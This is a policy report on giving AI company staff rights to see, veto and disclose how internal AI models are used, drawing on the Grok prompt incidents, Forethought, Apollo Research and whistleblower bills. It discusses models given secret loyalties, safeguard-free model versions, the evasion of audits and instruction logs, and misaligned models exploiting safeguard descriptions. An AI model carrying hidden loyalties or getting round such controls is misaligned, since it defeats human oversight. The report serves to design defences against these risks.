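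The law also would not clearly protect conversations like Korbak's with METR, since a private evaluator is not on the list of people to whom staff may report. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of covered employees' reports, which should provide the first public figures on how often AI safety staff take their concerns to the state.

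## Proposals for a staff right to know how AI models are used and instructed internally

California's reporting rules help employees who have already noticed something wrong. At most AI companies, employees have little reason to see how their colleagues, let alone executives, use the internal models, so a chief executive could misuse one for months without other employees noticing. Several researchers have proposed that companies tell more people what their internal models can do, what instructions the models follow and who uses them.

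### What leaders could hide

Outsiders can't fill this gap at present. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a product on sale generates complaints, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while a model used only within the company generates none.

Executives could restrict a stronger model to a small group. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Forethought expects that leaders might demand exclusive access, citing security or productivity. Other employees might know that the model exists without knowing what it can do.

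Executives could also run a large computing job without saying what it is for. Data centre engineers would see thousands of chips at work, but a job labelled as a routine experiment could be training a model to have a secret loyalty.

An executive could also use a model without its usual refusals. AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because researchers need them for testing and development. Such a version would also comply with an executive's request to search staff messages for critics.

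Changing a model's instructions takes fewer people than other ways of changing its behaviour. A system prompt is text that a company places ahead of every conversation to set how the model behaves. Someone with the right permissions can edit it in minutes, without retraining the model. Kwon and Casper warn that an employee could redirect an internal system towards harmful goals this way, either on purpose or by writing the prompt badly.

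### How insiders changed Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had recently arrived from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone. The company removed it.

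On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

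In July xAI added a line to Grok's published prompts instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days later Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the line. The company later blamed Grok's behavior on a separate code update, live for 16 hours, that had made it echo users' extremist posts.

No public evidence shows that Musk ordered any of these changes, but they show how easily someone inside a company can alter a model's instructions. In May xAI knew almost to the minute when the change happened, so it evidently kept a record, but the record did not prevent the change. Users noticed because Grok answers in public. A model used only by a few executives would have no public users to notice such a change. The July update also suggests that a log of instructions has to cover more than the system prompt, because other code can change a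 model's instructions.

### Whom the proposals would inform

Forethought gives employees the clearest role. It asks AI companies to share what their models can do, who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power. It also asks for the model specs, the safeguards against a power grab and the company's own estimate of the risk. Forethought would ideally make all of this public. Where publication would endanger national security or trade secrets, or help people misuse the models, it still wants the information to reach "a significant number of employees", government officials, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as independent auditors.

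Forethought also thinks employees and auditors should be able to use the company's best models for AI research. Otherwise an executive with a stronger model could give an AI a secret loyalty that nobody else had the tools to detect.

The recommendation does not specify how many employees count as a significant number or who would choose them. It is addressed to companies and governments, and staff could not enforce it unless a law or contract adopted it.

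*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, makes a narrower proposal. Before a company starts to use a model internally, it would give "cleared internal staff" and relevant government agencies details of the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures. A board and a technical team inside the company would oversee how people use the model, and each person's level of access would depend on what they need. Limiting access this way makes sense as a protection against spies, but it would be a poor check on a chief executive who controlled clearance, because they could exclude anyone likely to object.

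In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions that a developer should answer for regulators and the public, such as how long its models work without human steering, what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access to the internal models and how senior they are. The public would get summaries, and regulators or trusted outside experts would get the details. Charnock and colleagues say disclosure would also reassure board members and safety teams, but their plan gives staff no right to the answers.

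Their questions would still make a good template for a staff register, partly because their definition of an internal model includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can use it too. An executive who wanted to misuse AI might well start with a public model and alter its instructions.

The laws that Kwon and Casper examined also focus mostly on regulators. California and New York require large developers to send quarterly summaries about the risks of internal use, but the states do not get the underlying test results, and neither law provides for an independent check. European Union rules require a company to reassess a model when its capabilities change significantly, but the company decides what is significant. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal models but can get it only through oversight.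 An employee who had read a register of internal models could break the circle by telling a regulator which one to ask about.

A much more radical plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and want to check on each other. Nearly all AI research would become public, including the code and the experiments, while the trained models themselves stayed locked inside data centres. Staff would need no special right to see the research because anybody could see it. The plan includes a rough guess that about two thirds of new algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects. A company that tried this alone would also give its research to its competitors, so the plan is not much use as a model for staff rights in the near term.

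### A register of uses and a log of instructions

Parts of these proposals could be combined into a right that staff could actually use. The company would keep two records:

| Record | What each entry would contain |
|---|---|
| Register of internal uses | The model and version, its purpose, who approved it, who can use it, how much computing power it may use, and any safeguards it lacks |
| Log of instructions | The old and new wording, the time, who asked for the change, who made it and who reviewed it |

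Suppose the chief executive asks for a version of the company's best model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of what people ask it. The register would list those features, along with the number of users, say four, and the model's purpose, "strategy". Anyone reading the entry could ask why strategy work needs such a model. If the chief executive left the model out of the register, an engineer who came across it would know the rules had been broken without having to guess at motives.

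The log would have to cover the model spec, system prompts and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Forethought notes that technical staff constantly fine-tune models in their research, so a complete log would contain a huge number of harmless entries. It should therefore automatically list first any changes to whom a model obeys, what it conceals or whether it records its use.

Somebody might also try to rewrite the log afterwards. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model after training and keeping copies in several safe places. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. The same method would protect the log if every entry included the fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an entry from March would then change every fingerprint since March. A staff council and an outside auditor would notice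 the change if each kept a copy of the latest fingerprint.

A short version of both records could be enough for most employees. About 50 employees, the auditor and at least one outside director could read the full entries. Executives should not choose the 50. Staff could elect them, or the company could draw lots among people in different teams, which would make it hard to fill the group with loyalists. The group should include a few data centre engineers, who can compare the entries with what they see at work.

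Some entries would need redactions, even for these readers. Each redaction should leave a visible gap that gives the reason and names the person who redacted the text. Forethought wants independent auditors to have enough access to check that redactions are appropriate and that the remaining information is accurate. An auditor might read every passage redacted by an executive and a random sample of the others. The company could also agree that nobody may redact certain facts, above all whose instructions a model follows.

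Classified government work is the hardest case. Readers would need security clearance, which the government can refuse, and the government might be taking part in the misuse. An executive with something to hide would have good reason to put it inside a classified project.

### How staff could tell that the register is complete

Fingerprints protect existing entries but don't reveal missing ones. For large jobs, staff could compare the register with the total computing power available. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the register accounts for 69 million, and repairs and idle time for another 2 million, then 1 million are missing. That is about 1,400 chips running all month, enough for a serious training job. The totals should come from the data centre's own meters, because an executive who hid a job could also alter a summary.

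This comparison would miss an altered system prompt, because changing the prompt takes almost no extra computing power. A better defence against that is to have the servers run a model only if its fingerprint and instructions match an entry in the register. An executive who wanted to use an unregistered version would first have to get somebody to disable the block. Auditors could test the block by trying to run an unregistered model.

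Auditors could also inspect servers at random, though this works only against large abuses. If 200 of a company's 10,000 servers were running something unregistered, an auditor who checked 100 of them would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one, but only a 1% chance if a single server were involved. An executive could take a copy of the model elsewhere and run it on rented computers, so the register would need to list every copy that left the company's own machines.

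An executive could still evade any arrangement like this, but only by deceiving the data centre engineers and the auditor as well as the readers of the register. Each additional deception would require technical skill or help.

### Five people or fifty

Forethought argues for informing many employees partly because this raises the chance that at least one will speak up about an abuse. Suppose that each person who learns of an abuse has a 5% chance of speaking up and decides independently. With five people, the chance that all stay silent is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one speaks up is about 23%. With 50 people, that chance rises to about 92%.

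The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. If it were 1%, 50 people would give a 39% chance. The larger problem is that people's decisions are not independent. Everyone who knows about the abuse may have heard the same reassuring explanation from the same executive. They probably own shares in the company and would fear the same punishment. If the executive picked them, it may have been for their loyalty.

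A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the company's staff are frightened, perhaps because it has just dismissed somebody, and that frightened people never speak. At other times each person has a 10% chance of speaking. The average is still 5% per person, but the results are very different:

| People who know | Chance that somebody speaks, if they decide independently | Chance that somebody speaks, if fear affects everyone at once |
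|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The chance in the last column never rises above 50%, however many people the company informs, because in half of all cases everybody is afraid. Adding one outside auditor would help much more than adding another 50 employees. If the auditor had a 50% chance of reporting the abuse regardless of whether employees were afraid, the overall chance would rise from 50% to about 75%. It is also better to inform employees in different countries, under different managers, and with and without shares than to inform one large team, because they are less likely to all be afraid at once.

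People are also less likely to act if they think others will. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like somebody having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening too. If five people each had a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. An employee deciding whether to report an executive has more time and much more to lose, so the figures do not carry over. But the experiment suggests that informing ten times as many people could achieve far less than it would if each were as likely to act as someone who believed nobody else knew. A company could counter this by making particular readers responsible for particular entries, so that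 nobody could assume a colleague was checking.

Once one person has spoken, others can be more willing to support them, as when colleagues at Anthropic endorsed Jacob Coxon's criticisms. Colleagues who have read the same register could confirm a warning within hours, which would make it much harder for executives to dismiss it as one person's misunderstanding. But someone still has to come forward first, and that person takes the greatest risk.

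### Leaks, theft and privacy

The same arithmetic applies to the company's legitimate secrets, which are more likely to leak when more people can read them. If each reader has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking or selling something important, 50 readers create a risk of about 5% a year, while 5,000 readers make a leak almost certain. That is a strong argument for giving the full entries to dozens of people and a summary to everyone else.

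AI companies' secrets do get stolen. In 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and stole details of its technology, according to The New York Times. A register would be an obvious target for hackers. It would be less valuable to them than that forum if it told readers only that a training run exists, who ordered it and whom the model will obey, and left out the code and the methods that make the model work well.

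Even this much information could interest competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that details of a model family could reveal a new training run well before release. They propose informing auditors and regulators immediately and the public after a short delay. Staff who read the register should also be informed immediately, since a delay would give an executive who was misusing a model time to finish before they found out.

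A description of the safeguards could also help people get round them, and Charnock and colleagues say misaligned models might use it too. AI agents inside a company can often read its documents, so the company should keep the detailed part of the register on a system the agents cannot access.

Disclosure could also harm privacy. A record of everything employees ask an internal model could reveal an illness or a plan to leave, and executives could use it to look for critics. Executives also have legitimate reasons to keep some requests confidential, such as those about a merger or a dismissal. The register could avoid most of these problems by listing who has access to which model, and under what instructions, without including their requests. But someone still has to be able to read the requests, because a request can itself be an abuse of the model. An outside auditor who gives a written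 reason for reading them is probably the least bad choice.

Companies also have a less respectable objection, which is that records create legal risk. Forethought notes that a court could order a company to hand over its logs as evidence. An executive may see this as a reason to keep few records, but for the public it is one of the main benefits of keeping them. Records also help to improve safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had replayed the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitoring system, which raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

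### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who know a company's secrets also need to know whom they may discuss them with. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed around the start of October disagree about this. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, co-wrote Apollo Research's proposals on internal deployment.

OpenAI denies firing the three over safety concerns. On 1 October it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information* (2026) reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did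 not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

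Tomek Korbak and colleagues answer several accusations in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI models that are harder to monitor, and say the leak damaged their work. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported him. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Korbak says he tried to follow the company's policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the company was still writing them.

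OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and safety staff can break rules like anyone else. But colleagues who can't tell which kind of sharing got the three fired may all become frightened at once, as in the example above. In an earlier dispute, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had checked a brainstorming document about safety for anything sensitive, then shared it with outside researchers for feedback.

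On 29 October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Their letter also says that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, according to the letter, which cites The New York Times. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Congress in August, it did not mention these warnings.

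A register listing which tests ran without monitoring would have let dozens of other employees see the same gap, and Congress could have asked to see the entry. The register would not have forced executives to slow the tests down.

The dispute suggests two additions to the register. Each entry should name the outside bodies, such as an auditor or a regulator, with whom readers may discuss it. If the company takes away a reader's access, the register should record who decided this and why. An executive could still remove a troublesome reader, but the other 49 readers would know about it.

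## Proposals for staff rights to refuse, veto and disclose

An employee who finds an alarming entry in a register of internal models can refuse to work on the project, try to have it blocked, or warn someone outside the company. At most AI companies, the employee would do any of these at their own risk. Staff, researchers and legislators have proposed rights to do all three. The right to refuse is the simplest to grant, but automation would probably weaken it before the other two.

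### Refusing to take part

Medicine has had rights of refusal, usually called conscience clauses, for decades. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 lets staff refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in an abortion, unless the patient is at risk of death or grave permanent injury. In the United States, the Church Amendments of 1973 protect staff at many federally funded hospitals who refuse to help with abortions or sterilisations. Objectors need only a sincere moral or religious belief, and don't have to prove that the procedure is illegal or unsafe. A similar rule would help an engineer whose manager asked for an AI model with a secret loyalty, because no law clearly forbids building one.

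In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the British clause protects only people who take part directly in abortions, ruling against two Glasgow midwives who did not want to supervise colleagues during the procedures. An AI company would face the same question about engineers who allocate chips to a training run, review its code or prepare its data. A clause that covered only the people who start the run would leave out many of those most likely to notice a problem.

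Conscience clauses protect the objector, but someone else usually performs the procedure. About two thirds of Italy's gynaecologists decline to perform abortions. Their colleagues still perform tens of thousands a year, though some women have to travel to get one. Lovely notes that Palantir similarly took over Project Maven after Google let the contract lapse. He still thinks refusal is worthwhile, because workers at the next company also have leverage and may follow the example.

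A chief executive who wants a secret loyalty built into an AI model needs only enough willing people to do the job. Suppose ten engineers could each do it alone, and each independently has an even chance of refusing. All ten would refuse only about once in 1,000 cases.

Refusal is much more powerful when a rule requires a particular kind of person to take part. In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales with its usual three drugs only if an anaesthesiologist attended. The two anaesthesiologists who had agreed to attend withdrew hours beforehand on ethical grounds. The state then tried to use a single drug instead, but it found no licensed professional willing to inject it and called off the execution. California has executed nobody since, though later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also contributed.

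American law already lets some workers, such as those in aviation, refuse work that they reasonably believe would break the rules of their industry (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). The main federal bill on AI whistleblowers has no such provision. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend protecting people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. Their proposal would not cover orders that are alarming but legal, which staff could refuse under the broader right that DeepMind's London staff want, to refuse work on moral grounds.

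A company could also treat refusals as a warning. For example, if two people declined the same task, its rules could require a pause until an outside director had looked into it. Executives would then gain less by giving the task to a more compliant engineer.

### Three forms of veto

A right to refuse can stop a project only if nobody is willing to do it, whereas a veto lets a few people stop a project that everybody else would carry out.

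A ballot of all staff has the best claim to represent them, and executives would find it hard to buy thousands of votes. But a ballot takes days or weeks, and the company would have to tell every voter the secret they were voting on. Most would have little time to study it. A ballot therefore suits rare decisions that the company can discuss openly, such as whether to remove from its model spec a rule against helping with power grabs.

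An elected staff panel with the right to withhold consent can read confidential material and meet within hours. German works councils already have a similar right over software that can monitor staff. However, executives need to win over only a few people.

Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission for access to models without guardrails. Software can enforce this by blocking the model from starting until, say, three people have entered their own keys. Forethought also wants different teams to write the model spec, turn it into training data and train the model. This would make it much harder for someone on only one team to insert a secret loyalty, though people on different teams could still conspire.

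It matters who chooses the people with the keys, because the keys would do little to restrain a chief executive who could give them to three loyal deputies. The American military requires two people to be present whenever anybody has access to a nuclear weapon, which stops a rogue officer from acting alone. That rule doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch without anybody's agreement. The officers who receive the order check that it is authentic but don't judge whether it is wise. An AI company could avoid this weakness by giving the keys to an elected panel.

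### A panel of nine

Suppose staff elect a panel of nine, and nobody may use a model internally without its usual safeguards unless the panel approves. Most requests are honest, since researchers need such models for testing. The company has to decide how many votes block a request. If two votes block it, approval requires eight in favour. If blocking takes five votes, approval also requires five, and if it takes seven, approval requires only three.

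The calculations assume that members decide independently and that each has a 10% chance of voting against an honest request and a 60% chance of voting against an abusive one. These figures are guesses. The last two columns of the table show what happens if an executive has won over three members, who approve everything, or if a good disguise cuts each member's chance of voting against the abuse to 20%.

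| Votes needed to block | Honest requests blocked | Abuses blocked | Abuses blocked if three members approve everything | Abuses blocked if the request is well disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 99.6% | 96% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 73% | 23% | 2% |
| 7 | Almost none | 23% | None | 0.03% |

Requiring five votes to block a request stops nearly three quarters of abuses if every member is independent, and blocks only about one honest request in 1,100. But if an executive wins over three members, it stops fewer than a quarter of abuses. A two-vote rule protects much better against abuse when some members have been won over, but it blocks many honest requests. A seven-vote rule would give the staff very little protection even if every member were independent.

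The choice between the two-vote and five-vote rules depends on how much harm a missed abuse would do. If the panel receives 100 honest requests a year and one abusive request in ten years, the two-vote rule would block about 225 honest requests over the decade and the five-vote rule about one. But the two-vote rule would have a 99.6% chance of stopping the abusive request, compared with 73% under the five-vote rule. The two-vote rule is therefore better if one missed abuse does more harm than about 850 needless refusals. Giving a model a secret loyalty to the chief executive would do far more harm than that, but letting an engineer generate offensive jokes would not.

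A company can avoid much of this trade-off by making the first block temporary. Two votes could hold a request for three days while an outside auditor examines it, and five votes could then refuse it. About 23 honest requests a year would be delayed, and the auditor would usually examine an abusive one before the final vote. Under the five-vote rule, better information that raised each member's chance of opposing a disguised abuse from 20% to 60% would raise the panel's chance of blocking it from 2% to 73%. Lowering the threshold to two votes without better information would raise it only to 56%.

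### Exceptional acts and ordinary releases

The panel in this example has no say over public releases of new models. A veto over ordinary releases would be a much larger power. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a two-week delay would cost $140 million, and staff could threaten a delay to bargain for pay. Members would also have to weigh a model's risks against its usefulness. Honest people disagree about that, so a vote against a release would be weak evidence of misconduct.

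A staff veto over government contracts could bring a company into conflict with the government. Lovely recounts that Anthropic refused a Pentagon deal that lacked guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Trump administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Some staff would accept that consequence for the whole company, but many would not.

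A narrower veto could cover a short list of acts that would help somebody misuse a model for personal power:

- using a model without its usual safeguards
- changing whose instructions a model follows
- switching off the records of how people use a model
- copying a model to computers outside the company's control
- restricting the company's strongest model to a handful of people

An honest company would seldom need to do anything on this list except use models without safeguards, so a delay would do it little harm. To reduce requests for such models, Forethought suggests that a company could make one for a specific test, and perhaps delete it afterwards, instead of keeping one available. The list should also cover any weakening of the safeguards, because an executive could otherwise loosen them for every model and never have to ask for an exception.

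### Objections to a staff veto

Emergencies are the hardest practical problem. If hackers break into a company's network at night, its security team may need an unrestricted model to analyse the hackers' tools while most of the panel is asleep. Two members on call could approve this for 24 hours, after which the company would have to stop using the model unless the full panel agreed. Executives might declare one emergency after another, so the panel should be able to suspend this emergency procedure. Competition between AI companies is a weaker reason for haste, because few acts on the list would bring a product to market sooner. Competition is a better argument against a veto over releases, because the first company to accept one would be at a disadvantage unless the law bound its competitors too.

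Panel members could leak what they read. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a finding of serious risk is not necessarily a trade secret, even if the method behind it is. Panel members, like the readers of a register, would not need to see how the company trained a model.

Executives could try to win over panel members with promotions or shares. Limiting members to one term on fixed pay, and barring them from promotion for two years afterwards, would make this harder. These rules would also discourage ambitious people from standing for the panel.

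Staff might also elect people who approve everything because they want the company to win, especially if they own valuable shares. Such a panel could do only limited damage, since it could withhold approval but not give orders. The company would be about as safe as without a panel, although outsiders might wrongly believe that the panel was checking its decisions.

A chief executive could gradually change who elects the panel by hiring people who are unlikely to object. If a company doubled its workforce every year, people hired since the panel began would make up at least three quarters of the voters after two years. Reserving a few seats on the panel for outsiders would limit the effect.

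A company can also silence critics quickly by firing them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Because outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, a company could protect panel members better by requiring an outside director's consent before dismissing one.

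Finally, nobody outside the company elects the panel. As with the DeepMind union, this matters more for decisions about products and customers than for stopping one person from misusing a model. A legislature could also write the list of exceptional acts, so that the panel would apply a public rule.

### The Right to Warn letter

Staff may need to tell outsiders when a panel fails or approves something that one of its members finds indefensible. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to adopt four principles. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it protects reports of illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

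Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had recently risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign one of the company's lifelong bans on criticism. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, explained how the principles might work at an imaginary company. The table draws on his explanation.

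| What the company promises | Information covered | Examples from Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not to forbid criticism, or punish it by taking away benefits that staff have already earned | Public information and personal opinions | Bad: OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested equity of people who would not sign |
| 2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Confidential information related to the concern | Good: a report reaches every director, a regulator and a government expert at once. Bad: a phone line leads to one director, who can tell who is calling |
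| 3. To support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Good: staff post every month about how their safety work is going, including the failures. Bad: the company quietly reprimands anybody who posts something negative |
| 4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern | Good: an employee waits 30 days for an answer, receives none, and tells a reporter as little as necessary. Bad: an employee ignores a working process and posts intellectual property online |

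Employees also have obligations under the principles. Saunders gives two examples of employees who would not deserve protection. One uses an anonymous form to pass on intellectual property unrelated to any risk, hoping it will leak, and the other uses the monthly posts to complain about a manager.

The independent body is the part of the proposal that would help most against a power grab. Saunders suggests it could announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular subject. That would alert the public without revealing the details or exposing the employees.

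The illustrative 30-day wait would be too slow for some abuses, because a model with a secret loyalty might train its successor within a month. Three days would be more sensible for the acts on the short list. The principles are also voluntary, so an employee whose company broke one would usually have to rely on publicity or a separate law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would require only that they reasonably believe their report is right. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power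 to act.

A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the person and pay damages and twice the lost wages, with interest. Workers would first complain to the Labor Department, but could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. That deadline matters because the equivalent process in aviation can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that one investigation involving a Boeing whistleblower took nearly four years. No employment contract could waive these rights.

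An engineer who told a member of Congress about a secret loyalty would probably have a good claim under the bill, since the danger to national security is easy to explain. The bill sets a much lower bar for harm than California's SB 53 does. But the employer could argue that it had already responded appropriately, perhaps by opening a review that it controlled. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response, so that employees would have to show only the danger.

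The paper also points out that the bill does not protect people who go to the press, and that it would probably exclude researchers at outside organisations that test a company's models. Nor does the bill address visas, although many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them. The paper recommends fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the company proves otherwise.

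The double back pay may be less generous than it sounds, because courts disagree about whether it includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median yearly pay at about $557,000, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for two years would come to about $1.1 million, roughly what the engineer would have earned in salary and shares. If the share price had tripled in the meantime, the engineer would be far worse off than colleagues who had kept quiet.

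Six senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and one House member from each party backed a companion bill, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Supporters included 22 groups that wrote to the chair of the committee responsible for it, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports. Congress has not passed the bill, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action on it as of June 2026.

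That month two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. POGO, a group that monitors the government, reported in September that the House had approved its defence bill in July but that a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor had failed. Negotiators from the two chambers might therefore work from a Senate committee's text, and the amendment's supporters would then have to persuade them to add it. If the protections do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

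### When the company no longer needs its staff

All these rights are easier to win while companies depend on their researchers, and Lovely argues that this dependence is near its peak. AI researchers are irreplaceable for now, and their work is hugely valuable, but the industry's central aim is to automate it. If the industry succeeds, companies can replace their most expensive workers with chips, and researchers will lose their leverage before everybody else does. Lovely therefore wants researchers to use their leverage now, though he doubts they could stop their employers from pursuing automation.

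There is good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work at AI companies. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they said they used Claude for about 60% of their work, but most could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. Sam Altman has set OpenAI a target of fully automating AI research by 2028.

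The effect of a strike depends on whether AI's work relies on people's, as well as on these figures. Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research and people do the rest. If the two kinds of work are separate, a strike by all staff would slow research by a fifth. If every project needs a person at some point, to choose an experiment or check a result, a strike would eventually stop all research. Staff may therefore keep their power until AI can do the last necessary task, and then lose it quickly.

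The number of people who hold that power could shrink well before then. If 20 researchers with AI agents can do what 200 once did, each resignation would hurt the company more, but a chief executive would need to win over only 20 people and could choose them for their loyalty.

Forethought argues that employees should keep their influence over AI development even after a company could replace them. It proposes that different human teams control different stages, even when AI can do all the work. It gives some reasons these arrangements could last. Other powerful people would lose influence if a leader removed the arrangements, so they could resist. Many leaders might also never try to seize power without an easy opportunity. This is a reasonable case for setting up the checks early, but it does not explain why a company would keep paying people it no longer needed.

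A staff right to refuse would lose most of its effect under full automation, because the company could give the task to a model instead. Forethought recommends training models to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties, and these refusals would replace some of the lost human ones. But a version of the model without safeguards would comply, so a staff veto over the use of such versions would become more important.

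A right to disclose would still protect remaining staff, and former employees too under the Senate bill, but fewer people would have anything to report. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. A chief executive could try to remove that behaviour, so that change should also need the panel's approval.

The panel's veto depends least on workers being hard to replace. Nine people can hold the keys to a model whether the company employs 5,000 others or none, provided that executives cannot dismiss them or replace the software that checks the keys. The panel's elections would be a weak point, though. If only 60 employees remained and 20 of them were executives and their assistants, the chief executive would start with a third of the votes. To reduce this risk, former employees could keep their votes for some years, or an outside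 body could fill some of the seats.

Legislation could also keep people involved in AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal agency require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The agency could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Companies would then need some human staff by law, much as California needed an anaesthesiologist, and a refusal by those staff could again stop a project. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.
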